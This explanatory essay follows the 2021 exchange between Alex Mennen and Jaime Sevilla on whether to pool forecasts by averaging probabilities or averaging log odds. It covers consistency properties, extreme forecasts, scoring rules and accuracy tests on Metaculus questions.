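# "Average probabilities, not log odds": Alex Mennen's 2021 reply to Jaime Sevilla on pooling forecasts

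## The two averages and the situation each side has in mind

Pooling means combining several probabilities for the same event into one. Anyone who asks several experts the same question, or runs several models on it, has to pool the results, and the most common way is to take the ordinary average. In the autumn of 2021, Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who ran forecasting workshops and had support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended a different average as the default. Alex Mennen, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum about rational thinking, replied that season in defense of the ordinary one.

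Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021) starts with an example. One expert gives proposition X a probability of 1%, and another gives it 10%. You know nothing about the subject and have no idea which expert to trust. Mennen would give X a probability of 5.5%. The popular answer he was writing against is about 3.2%.

### How the two rules work

The 5.5% is the sum of 1% and 10% divided by two. The 3.2% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% becomes 1:99 and 10% becomes 1:9. The geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. The square root of 99 × 9 is about 29.8, so the pooled odds are 1:29.8, which is a probability of 1 in 30.8, or 3.2%.

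For n forecasts the two rules are:

- Averaging probabilities: p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- Averaging log odds: o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o)

The second rule gets its name from an equivalent calculation. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they run from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 50% at zero. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, averaging the log odds gives the logarithm of the geometric mean of the odds. In base 2, the two experts' log odds are −6.6 and −3.2. Their average is −4.9, which again corresponds to odds of 1:29.8.

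Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the old odds by a factor that measures how strongly the evidence favours the event. On the log-odds scale this multiplication becomes addition, so each piece of evidence moves the forecast a fixed distance up or down. For this reason, a commenter on Sevilla's earlier LessWrong post *Aggregating forecasts* described the geometric mean of the odds as the midpoint of the forecasters' evidence.

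Another commenter there explained why the rule takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities. Suppose Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 89%, and the geometric mean of their probabilities of no rain, 20% and 1%, is 4.5%, so the two results don't add up to 100%. Pooling their odds of 4:1 and 99:1 gives a 95.2% chance of rain, and the same calculation for no rain gives 4.8%, so these results do add up to 100%.

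The choice hardly matters for middling forecasts. Averaging forecasts of 30% and 60% as probabilities gives 45%, while averaging their log odds and converting back to a probability gives 44.5%. The results differ more when some forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

### The order of the exchange

In *Aggregating forecasts*, Sevilla described himself as "confused" and said he mostly used geometric means because of a weak intuition. By 3 September 2021, he was confident enough to publish a post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommending the geometric mean of odds as the default. Readers asked for a less sweeping recommendation, and on 6 October he responded with a flowchart of exceptions in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*.

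Mennen's post went up on 12 November. It is only loosely a reply to Sevilla, since Mennen argued against "one popular answer" and named nobody. That same evening a reader linked Sevilla's two posts in the comments. Mennen then commented on the September post, explaining that he had just argued for the opposite thesis and objecting to Sevilla's arguments one by one. Sevilla replied at length. On 29 December Sevilla published another post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), and Mennen commented on that too.

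### Sevilla's default

Sevilla wanted a simple rule for someone who has collected several predictions and has no time to work out why they differ. His example came from an article by Luisa Rodriguez, which used four estimates of the chance of a nuclear war in a given year: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Rodriguez averaged the probabilities, which gives 1.1%. Averaging log odds gives a little over 0.8%. The two results differ by less than 0.3 percentage points, but their odds differ by a factor of 1.3, which Sevilla thought could matter to anyone who uses the figure as a starting point for further updating.

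Sevilla based his recommendation on a better record of accuracy, on external Bayesianity (pooling and then updating on agreed evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling), and on the rule's sensitivity to extreme forecasts. He acknowledged that some of this support was thin. He cited one study with direct empirical support, and later conceded to critics that his evidence did not establish when his rule is better.

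### Mennen's mixture

Mennen describes a situation in which averaging the probabilities is exactly the right thing to do. Suppose one of the two experts is well calibrated and has taken account of all the available information, while the other's number adds nothing. You cannot tell which is which, even after hearing both numbers. Then there is a 50% chance that the right probability is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 10%, and the laws of probability leave no freedom about the rest:

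0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

The result is a mixture, an average of the forecasts weighted by the chance that each is the right one. The same calculation works for models instead of experts, and the weights can be unequal if you trust one source more than another.

The condition about hearing both numbers matters. If only a well-informed person would give a forecast of 1%, then hearing it should raise your trust in whoever gave it, and the weights are no longer equal. The sum is still an average of the probabilities, but an unequally weighted one.

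Mennen applied the same reasoning to a single person's betting limits. Most people who consider which bets they would accept on X find a range of odds at which they wouldn't bet either way. In the example from his comments to Sevilla, you would bet on X at any odds implying a probability below 2%, bet against it at any odds implying more than 50%, and refuse everything in between. This leaves open what probability you actually assign to X.

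His answer is that the gap exists because another person's willingness to bet against you is evidence that they know something. The lower limit is the probability you would settle on if your opponent had evidence against X, and the upper limit is the probability you would settle on if the evidence favoured X. If you think the two cases are equally likely, your probability now is the average of 2% and 50%, which is 26%. Averaging the log odds of the limits would give 12.5%.

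Sevilla said that he did not fully follow this or see what it had to do with pooling experts. Mennen agreed that it had nothing to do with experts. He was writing about several probabilities for one event, whatever their source, including a person's own limits. The argument establishes which kind of average applies, but its support for the number is weaker because the equal weights are an assumption. If you thought it three times as likely that an informed opponent would have evidence against X, the same reasoning would give 14%. Mennen called the simple average of the two limits a rough approximation.

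### What they agree on

Sevilla's flowchart already covered Mennen's central case. Sevilla wrote that averaging log odds is the default for experts' all-things-considered views, but that someone combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions should average the probabilities. His example was a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, made once assuming it will come from methods like today's and once assuming it will come from emulated beings. Only one of those assumptions can be true, so the forecasts combine by the same calculation as in Mennen's case.

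In another part of the flowchart, Sevilla deals with badly calibrated outliers. He would drop them and average the log odds of the rest or, if they can't be dropped, take the median, because a single extreme forecast can't move it far. He also thought that how forecasts are weighted matters much more in practice than which average is used, and suggested giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records.

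Mennen and Sevilla would treat a set of rival models the same way, but they disagree about the ordinary case, a handful of human forecasts of unknown origin. Replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had said that he often thinks of such problems as mixtures, Sevilla suggested that averaging probabilities is for hedgehogs and averaging log odds is for foxes. A hedgehog reasons from one set of assumptions and does not hedge. A fox weighs several sets of assumptions, including other people's arguments, before giving a number. With two hedgehogs, it is reasonable to suppose that one is right and the other wrong, whereas two foxes have each done some mixing already, and each probably knows something the other does not.

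The distinction is useful, but it supports Sevilla's default less than the slogan implies. It gives a reason to doubt that Mennen's mixture describes foxes, but no reason to think the midpoint of their log odds is the right answer for them. Sevilla admitted that he was relying on intuition for this step and had only a poor argument.

The line between the two situations is also hard to draw. A commenter under the flowchart post pointed out that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, and that a person's considered judgement is itself a kind of model. Sevilla speculated in reply that the deciding factor is how far the forecasters are looking at different information. In the same thread, he applied his own exception when someone asked about estimates of extinction risk that spanned many orders of magnitude. The estimates came from fitting different probability distributions to the same data.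 Sevilla preferred to average the probabilities because he thought the main uncertainty was whether very large disasters are much more common than the milder distributions imply, and an average of probabilities takes account of that possibility. The person asking stayed with the median.

### When the answer lies outside the range

Both rules always return a number between the lowest and highest forecasts. Mennen gave an example in which any such number is wrong. Everyone initially gives a proposition 50%. Two experts then collect independent evidence, and each comes back at 25%. In odds, each has moved from 1:1 to 1:3, so each has found evidence that counts against the proposition by a factor of three. Someone who learns both results should apply both factors, which gives 1:9, or 10%, whereas both averages give 25%.

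If everyone had instead started at 10%, or odds of 1:9, an expert who moved to 25% would have found evidence in favour by a factor of three. Two such experts would give a combined factor of nine and bring the odds to 1:1, so the same two forecasts would now imply a probability of 50%.

People make this mistake even without using a formula. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein report that individuals do not recognise that two weak signals of a rare event together are strong evidence for it. This is the situation in Mennen's second version.

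One of Mennen's readers objected that the experts' starting point often doesn't affect the pooled answer. Suppose the two experts each draw a large sample from an urn and find that about a quarter of the balls are black. Whatever they believed before, both now give a 25% chance that the next ball is black, and the pooled answer should clearly be 25% too. Mennen replied that this evidence is not independent in the sense he meant. Both samples measure the share of black balls in the urn, so each expert could have predicted that the other would find roughly the same share, and the second sample mostly repeats the first.

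Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in the philosophical literature, in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*. They derive the pooled belief from the evidence behind each person's belief, and the result may or may not match any form of average, depending on that evidence. They note that an earlier rule, which multiplies the odds together, gives the same result as theirs when the signals are independent and the prior is uniform. Those are the conditions of Mennen's first version, where 1:3 times 1:3 gives 1:9.

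When a reader raised another case of independent evidence, Mennen replied that he had made the same point himself, and that he claimed only that averaging probabilities is "often reasonable" while averaging log odds never is. He had also called averaging log odds "senseless" in his post, but later withdrew the word because the rule seemed to perform well on real forecasts.

Ord gave an example in which multiplying the evidence fails too. Three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately tell you the chance that C will win. Both say 50%. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%. Any average of 50% and 50% is 50%. Treating the two reports as independent evidence gets closer, but only to 67%, because each report doubles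 the odds from a starting chance of one in three.

Sevilla accepted the general point but thought the example atypical, because the two players' knowledge fits together in an unusual way. He later made this more precise in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, using a condition from Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden which requires, roughly, that each further forecast adds less than the one before. The card game violates this condition, because A's report alone raises C's chance from 33% to 50%, and B's report then raises it to 100%. Sevilla thought the condition plausible for ordinary forecasting but did not claim that it always holds.

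## Do the pooled numbers stay consistent?

Anyone who pools forecasts will probably want to use the result, for example by combining it with other probabilities or updating it when news arrives. That only works if the pooled numbers are consistent with one another. One of Sevilla's main arguments for averaging log odds is that it keeps them consistent. Mennen's first argument against it is that it makes them inconsistent, but he and Sevilla mean different kinds of consistency.

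### Three outcomes that add up to 97%

In Mennen's example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and each of three experts favours a different one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Averaging log odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Averaging probabilities | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The experts' odds for A are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3. Their geometric mean is about 1:2.1, a probability of 32.5%. B and C get the same pooled probability, so the three add up to about 97%, although one of the events is certain to happen. Someone who sold a bet paying one dollar on each event at these prices would collect about 97 cents and have to pay out a dollar.

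The pooled numbers in the example also break additivity, the rule that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B cannot both happen. If C has a probability of 32.5%, then "A or B" has 67.5%, but the probabilities of A and B add up to only 65%. Mennen adds that the example is symmetric across the three experts and the three events, so any rule that treats them alike has to give each event one third for the probabilities to add up to 100%.

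Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because each expert's numbers add up to 100% and so their averages do too. Mennen points out that the same is true of any linear constraint, meaning a requirement that some weighted sum of the probabilities equals a fixed number, as long as every expert satisfies it.

One commenter called the example "somewhat contrived", because averaging log odds does make the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. That is enough for a single yes/no question, but forecasters often ask which of several candidates will win, or in which decade something will happen, and then the probabilities of all the possible answers need to add up to 100%.

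### Renormalizing

Two readers suggested rescaling the three numbers so that they add up to 100%. One of them defended this by arguing that the probabilities only have to add up to 100% because you know that exactly one of the events will happen, and that rescaling takes that knowledge into account.

Mennen objected that the pooled probability then depends on which other questions you ask. A's pooled probability is 32.5% if you ask the experts only about A, but 33.3% if you also ask about B and C and rescale. He added that asking about B and C can only raise A's probability, whatever the experts say.

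When the question is only about A, the rule compares the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for A, 31.5%, with the geometric mean of their probabilities for "not A", 65.5%. Asking about B and C separately replaces the 65.5% with the sum of the geometric means for B and C. Each is 31.5%, so the sum is 63%. Because 63% is less than 65.5%, A's share of the total is larger.

This is an instance of a general inequality. If expert i gives B a probability of bᵢ and C a probability of cᵢ, then

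(b₁ × … × bₙ)^(1/n) + (c₁ × … × cₙ)^(1/n) ≤ ((b₁ + c₁) × … × (bₙ + cₙ))^(1/n)

The left side is the value of "not A" when you ask about B and C separately, and the right side is its value when you treat them as one outcome. Splitting "not A" can therefore lower its value but never raise it. Rescaling the three 32.5% figures directly can't lower A either, because the inequality also implies that pooled probabilities of this kind never add up to more than 100%.

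A change that can only go one way is a problem for any method of forming beliefs. If you know that the answers to your next questions might raise your probability for A but cannot lower it, you should raise it before asking. The experts' disagreement about B and C could in principle be evidence about A, but then some patterns of disagreement would have to be evidence against A.

Philosophers who write about the rule include the list of outcomes in its definition. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* defines it only over a chosen partition, which is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Elkin and Pettigrew's 2024 survey, *Opinion Pooling*, gives an example in which the choice of list changes the result. Two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan, both give no rain a probability of 50%. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and Stefan gives the reverse. Pooling over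 "rain" and "no rain" keeps the probability of no rain at 50%, but pooling over all three outcomes raises it to 51.5%.

The difference can be larger than that. Suppose two people start with no idea how a coin is biased, and each tosses it 100 times. One gets 90 heads and the other gets 50, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 89.2% and 50%. Averaging the log odds of these two forecasts gives 74.2%. You could instead apply the geometric rule to their beliefs about the coin's bias, then use the result to calculate the probability of heads. A theorem in Pettigrew and Weisberg's paper implies that this gives 69.6%, exactly the average of the two probabilities. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would say 69.8%.

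### Sevilla's aggregation paradox

Sevilla at first accepted the three-outcome example as evidence against averaging log odds. He later changed his mind and wrote a separate LessWrong post about what he called the aggregation paradox. He argued there that the problem comes from merging B and C into "not A", not from pooling.

His paradox is about evidence. Suppose an expert tells you how strongly some evidence supports each outcome, in the form of three factors, e₁:e₂:e₃, and leaves the prior to you. You multiply your prior odds, p₁:p₂:p₃, by these factors. If you only care about A, you would like a single factor for "not A". That factor is

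(p₂ × e₂ + p₃ × e₃) / (p₂ + p₃)

This is an average of e₂ and e₃, weighted by how likely you thought B and C were. Two people who agree about A can therefore need different factors for the same evidence. A commenter gave the example of a coin that you think has a 50% chance of being fair. You toss it and see heads. The chance that it's fair falls to 33% if the only alternative is a coin that always lands heads, but rises to 100% if the only alternative is one that always lands tails.

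Sevilla concluded that there is no objective way to summarize an update over three outcomes as an update over two. He thought the mistake in Mennen's example was turning the second expert's odds of 1:2:1 into 1:3.

He is right about evidence, but that doesn't justify the pooling rule, because Mennen's experts are reporting beliefs, and you don't need a prior to merge beliefs. For example, someone who gives B 50% and C 25% gives "not A" 75%. Sevilla makes this distinction in his own post, where he says that to merge outcomes, you add beliefs but average updates.

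Treating the experts' numbers as updates doesn't remove the inconsistency in the example either. With an even prior over the three events, Sevilla's recommended averaging turns the experts' factors into 2:1, 1:1.5 and 1:1.5. Their geometric mean is about 0.96:1. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:2 by this mean gives a probability of 32.5%, the same as before. Sevilla acknowledged that his averaged summaries are only approximate when one update follows another.

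Mennen commented on this post too, and first considered a possible defense of averaging log odds, the rule he had criticized. The rule might implicitly assume that all the listed outcomes start out equally likely. A would then start at 50% in a question about A alone and at 33% in a question about all three outcomes, so different answers would be unsurprising.

Mennen tested this idea on forecasts of a continuous quantity. An even prior over the side length of a square is not an even prior over its area, so if the rule depended on a hidden even prior, pooling forecasts of the side length and pooling forecasts of the area should give incompatible results. He showed that the results always match, and he dropped the idea.

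He concluded that the mismatch comes entirely from the experts' different beliefs about what happens if A is false. In that case, expert 1 thinks B and C are equally likely, expert 2 thinks B is twice as likely as C, and expert 3 thinks C is twice as likely as B. If all three split "not A" between B and C in the same proportions, A would get the same pooled probability either way. Sevilla agreed with this diagnosis. It is awkward for his rule, because the pooled probability of A then depends on a disagreement that only matters if A doesn't happen.

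Mennen wants a pooling method to give the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. Statisticians call this property marginalization. The statistician Kevin McConway proved that when there are three or more outcomes, only weighted averages of probabilities have it. Every other rule, including the median, sometimes gives inconsistent results, as averaging log odds does.

Sevilla had already cited the statistician Dennis Lindley, who argued in 1983 that marginalization is a flawed requirement. As Sevilla presents the argument, summarizing each forecast before pooling loses information. That is a reasonable case for letting the experts' views on B and C affect the pooled probability of A. But it gives little support to averaging log odds, under which those views can raise A's probability but never lower it.

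### Pooling before or after the evidence

Sevilla prefers a kind of consistency called external Bayesianity. If the experts agree on how strongly some evidence bears on an event, pooling their forecasts before updating on that evidence gives the same result as pooling them afterward.

Suppose one expert gives an event a probability of 50% and another gives it 10%, which are odds of 1:1 and 1:9. New evidence then favours the event by a factor of three.

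- Averaging log odds: pooling first gives 1:3, and the evidence raises this to 1:1, or 50%. Updating first moves the experts to 3:1 and 1:3, and pooling these gives 1:1 again.
- Averaging probabilities: pooling first gives 30%, and the evidence raises this to 56.25%. Updating first moves the experts to 75% and 25%, which average to 50%.

Sevilla found the property compelling because it makes the group look to an outsider like one person who updates by Bayes' rule. He still considered it a weaker argument than the evidence on accuracy, because averaging probabilities also has good theoretical properties.

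He also said that averaging log odds is the only method with this property, apart from versions that give the experts unequal weights. This claim comes from a theorem in Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984). The theorem applies to a group that agrees on how to interpret some data. It shows that the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that add up to one is the only rule that gives the same result in both orders, under what Genest calls "certain regularity conditions".

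In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) described all externally Bayesian pooling rules, but had to add conditions to single out the geometric mean. Dietrich proves a similar uniqueness result in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, but only when there are more than two possible outcomes.

The claim of uniqueness is false for a single yes/no question, the case Sevilla was writing about, because the median has the property too. Agreed evidence moves every forecast the same distance on the log-odds scale, so the middle forecast stays in the middle. With forecasts of 10%, 20% and 50% and the same evidence as before, the median goes from 20% to 43% whether you update before or after pooling.

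### Should the evidence change the weights?

Mennen thought external Bayesianity was a bad property for any rule that gives the experts equal weight. Evidence about the event is also evidence about the experts, because some of them will have expected that evidence more than others. Someone who gives them equal weight both before and after seeing the evidence is ignoring what it shows about them.

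The example with experts at 50% and 10% can test this. Suppose the evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the event was going to happen and a 20% chance if it wasn't, which makes the factor of three. The first expert should have expected it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. If you trusted them equally before, you should now trust them in the ratio 0.40 to 0.24, which gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Updating first and then averaging with these weights gives

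0.625 × 75% + 0.375 × 25% = 56.25%

This is exactly the result of pooling first. Elkin and Pettigrew credit the general formula to Howard Raiffa, who published it in 1968. By that formula, a weighted average gives the same answer in both orders if each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the expert assigned to the evidence.

Averaging log odds is no longer consistent if you adjust the weights this way. With weights of 0.625 and 0.375, pooling the updated forecasts gives 56.8%, whereas pooling first with equal weights and then updating gives 50%. Someone who averages log odds therefore cannot both keep external Bayesianity and learn from the evidence which expert to trust.

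Sevilla replied that he wasn't sure he followed. He agreed that the weights should change with new evidence about the experts, but he didn't see any such evidence arriving during pooling. Mennen answered that it arrives earlier, with the evidence that the experts update on.

Elkin and Pettigrew side with Mennen here, using an example about horse racing. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very likely won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They are equally expert, so their views on today's race start with equal weight. Then both learn that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record, so his view should get more weight, but external Bayesianity does not allow that change.

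Mennen's objection is sound, though the exact weights depend on his assumption that one expert is right and the other adds nothing. If both experts know something useful, the evidence should still shift some trust towards the one who expected it, but the formula no longer gives the size of that shift.

Changing the weights also solves a puzzle that Sevilla raised about annual probabilities. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1%. Averaging these probabilities gives 5.05% a year, which implies a 40% chance of failure within ten years. But the experts' ten-year figures are 65% and 1%, which average to 33%. Sevilla noticed that averaging probabilities and averaging log odds both produce this kind of inconsistency.

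Mennen replied that the mistake is to hold the pooled annual risk constant. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the more optimistic expert, so the annual risk should fall, to 4.8% in the second year and further after that. The ten-year total is then 33%.

### Which property to give up

Elkin and Pettigrew point out that no pooling rule can have all four of these properties: it is externally Bayesian, it keeps any probability that all the experts agree on, it bases the pooled probability of each event only on the forecasts for that event, and it doesn't simply copy one expert.

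Dietrich would give up averaging, because he considers a group's failure to follow Bayes' rule "a death penalty for the averaging rule". His argument assumes that the group's beliefs at any time depend only on what its members believe at that time. This assumption rules out Mennen's solution, which requires remembering what each expert said before the evidence came in.

The assumption makes sense if the aim is to say what a group believes. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company's board that is liable for an injury if it thought the injury likely enough. The board's liability would be arbitrary if it depended on whether someone pooled the members' beliefs before or after updating them. But a person who collects forecasts to get a good estimate can keep the old ones and adjust the weights, so Dietrich's argument is much weaker for the problem Mennen and Sevilla were discussing.

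Elkin and Pettigrew worry more about another flaw in averaging. Suppose two experts agree that events X and Y are independent. One gives each event 80%, and the other gives each 20%. They therefore give 64% and 4% to both events happening, which average to 34%. But the pooled probability of each event is 50%, so the pooled probability of both would be 25% if the events were still independent. Elkin and Pettigrew cite an argument that a group with such beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

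In Mennen's situation, however, 34% is right. If X happens, the expert who gave the high numbers is more likely to be the reliable one, which makes Y more likely. So someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should treat X and Y as evidence about each other, even if each expert is sure they are unrelated.

External Bayesianity also applies only to evidence that all the experts have seen. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) makes the choice of rule depend on whether the experts' forecasts come from shared or private information. In the earlier example, suppose only the expert at 50% sees the evidence and moves to 75%, while the other stays at 10%. Averaging their log odds gives 37%, which counts only half of the evidence, measured in log odds. Pooling first and then applying the evidence in full would give 50%.

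Multiplying the experts' odds, instead of taking the geometric mean, would count such private evidence in full but count shared evidence twice. Dietrich proves that no rule can handle both kinds correctly when the evidence lies outside the events the group assigns probabilities to. A weather forecast is evidence of this sort for a group that has beliefs only about the weather.

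## Extreme forecasts and the record of accuracy

Sevilla's other main argument for averaging log odds is that the pooled forecast should respond to the strength of the evidence behind an extreme forecast. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with privileged information gives it 0.1%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.05%. If the insider had said 0.01% instead, the average would be 5.005%, so a tenfold change in the insider's forecast makes almost no difference. Averaging log odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

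### What an extreme forecast tells you

Mennen replied that the example assumes the insider is better informed, which neither rule takes into account, and that someone who knows this should give the insider more weight whichever average they use. With 90% of the weight on the insider, averaging the probabilities gives 1.09% when the insider's forecast is 0.1% and 1.009% when it is 0.01%. This answers the complaint that 5% is too high, but the result still barely changes with the insider's forecast. Sevilla answered that the example works just as well with two equally knowledgeable experts, because it still seems bad to discard the information in the extreme forecast.

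That reply assumes that an extreme number reflects strong evidence, and Mennen's post includes a case in which it doesn't. Two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. The first thinks every sequence is equally likely, so each has a probability of about one in a million. The second gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's forecast for that sequence is far more extreme, but the second expert is the one claiming to know something remarkable about the coin. Averaging the probabilities gives 5%, while averaging the log odds gives about 0.03%. The strength of the evidence depends on how far a forecaster has moved from the starting probability, which here is one in a million, not 50%.

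Mennen also worried about unreliable sources. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one forecaster in ten can move the average probability by at most ten percentage points. Log odds have no limits, so the same forecaster can move the average log odds by any amount. If nine people say 10% and the tenth says one in a trillion, averaging probabilities gives 9% and averaging log odds gives 0.87%.

For rare events, though, a single high forecast can dominate the ordinary average. One of Mennen's readers imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1%, which would make a ticket look like a good buy, while averaging log odds gives about 1 in 20 million. Another reader kept the numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people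 reason from the length of the sequence, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. In this case 1 in 10 is the forecast to trust, but you couldn't tell that from the numbers alone.

### Models that favor log odds

Another reader built a simulation in which averaging log odds does better for a good reason. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up and down at random as evidence arrives. Each expert sees the probability at one random moment and reports it. The experts are calibrated, meaning events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, but nobody knows when each of them looked.

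The expert who looked last has the best forecast. You don't know who that is, but later forecasts tend to be more extreme, because the probability has had more time to move away from 50%. Extreme forecasts should therefore get more weight, and averaging log odds gives them more. In the simulation, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by a larger margin when the probability moved faster.

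Mennen first objected that the experts were overconfident, but he had misread the model and withdrew the objection. He praised the reader for finding a case where averaging log odds works better "for compelling reasons". The argument depends on the probability starting at 50%. If it had started at 1%, a forecast of 20% would suggest that the expert had looked late, but averaging log odds would move the result less towards 20% than averaging probabilities would.

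A different reader suggested that each forecaster might know the correct log odds but add some random error. Mennen pointed out that averaging log odds is then wrong even for a single forecast, because it leaves the forecast unchanged. The forecast needs adjusting for the likely error, and errors that are symmetric in log odds are not symmetric in probability. The reader accepted this, but noted that averaging log odds gets closer to the right answer as the number of forecasters grows, while averaging probabilities does not. Suppose the correct probability is 10%, half the forecasters report odds nine times too high, and half report odds nine times too low. Their forecasts are 50% and 1.2%. Averaging log odds gives 10%, and averaging probabilities gives 25.6%.

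Mennen's claim that averaging log odds is never correct is too strong for a single yes/no question. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each common rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternative cases applies, as in Mennen's mixture. Averaging log odds is right when two forecasters start from 50%, have independent evidence, and each report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

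For example, one forecaster finds evidence that favors the event by a factor of 10, but exaggerates and reports odds of 100:1, or 99%. The other finds nothing and reports 50%. Averaging log odds gives the right answer, 10:1 or 91%, while averaging probabilities gives 74.5%. Averaging log odds works here only because the exaggeration is just large enough to cancel the effect of taking an average. If both had reported their evidence accurately, the right method would have been to multiply their odds.

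### The two averages and the two scores

Eric Neyman, who studies how to combine forecasts, told Sevilla about a link between the two averages and the two usual measures of accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both, but confident mistakes raise the log score much more. If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 1.00, and log scores of 4.6 and 9.2.

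In Neyman's example, one expert says 10% and another says 50%. Whether or not the event happens, reporting 30%, the average of the probabilities, improves your expected Brier score by 0.04 compared with repeating the forecast of an expert picked at random. No other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. Under the log score, the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.11, which you get by reporting 25%, the result of averaging the log odds.

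Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, proved that this holds for any number of experts, and for unequal weights if you pick the random expert in proportion to those weights. They extended the result to other scores that reward honest forecasts, each with its own matching average.

Neyman thought that averaging log odds works better in practice under both scores, so he didn't conclude that you should choose the average to match the score. He advised asking whether the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters to you. If it does, you have a reason both to use the log score and to average log odds. If both numbers might as well be zero, you can average probabilities. The theorem is about guaranteed improvement over a random expert, so it doesn't show which average is more accurate on real questions.

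### The record on human forecasts

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) provided Sevilla's main evidence, using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its method averages the log odds and then extremizes the result, which means multiplying it by a factor above 1 to push the forecast away from 50%. A factor of 2, for example, turns odds of 1:3 into 1:9, so 25% becomes 10%. The method beat several widely used pooling rules. According to Sevilla, averaging log odds without extremizing also beat the median and the average of the probabilities.

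Sevilla found one other experiment, by David Seaver in 1978, in which 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions. Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds did about equally well. Sevilla noted that the forecasts were all between 5% and 95%, where the two averages differ little.

The comments on his September post contain more evidence. A reader called SimonM tested the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. SimonM tried each rule twice, once weighting all forecasts equally and once giving recent forecasts more weight.

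| | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities in every column. But the weights mattered more, since averaging probabilities with extra weight on recent forecasts beat averaging log odds with equal weights.

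Mennen withdrew the word "senseless" because of results like these, but he was still not convinced that the rule's theoretical properties arise naturally in any circumstances.

SimonM also tested the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, without making the results for "yes" and "no" add up to 100%, and it did slightly better still. This rule pulls forecasts towards zero, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen. A rule can evidently do well in a test like this by offsetting the bias of a particular crowd. Sevilla recommended this one for a while as a correction for that bias, then withdrew the recommendation when a later run no longer showed an advantage.

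### Does extremizing explain the result?

Mennen suspected that averaging log odds had won in a similar way. He argued that it always gives more extreme results than averaging probabilities, and that the forecasters in these tests had been underconfident. Any rule that pushed the results away from 50% would then have scored better. He predicted that averaging log odds would lose its advantage if you extremized each average by its best factor.

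Sevilla tested this prediction on Metaculus questions by trying factors between 1 and 3. The scores below are from his December post, which used 899 questions and gave more weight to recent forecasts.

| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Averaging probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Averaging log odds, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Averaging probabilities, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |

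Extremizing both averages closes most of the gap between them. The difference in the log score falls from 0.022 to 0.005, and the difference in the Brier score from 0.006 to 0.001. Extremized averaging of probabilities also beats plain averaging of log odds, which was Sevilla's original default. Mennen was mostly right about these questions, although log odds kept a small lead. Sevilla already knew the outcomes when he chose the extremizing factors, so the table can't show how well either method would have done on new questions.

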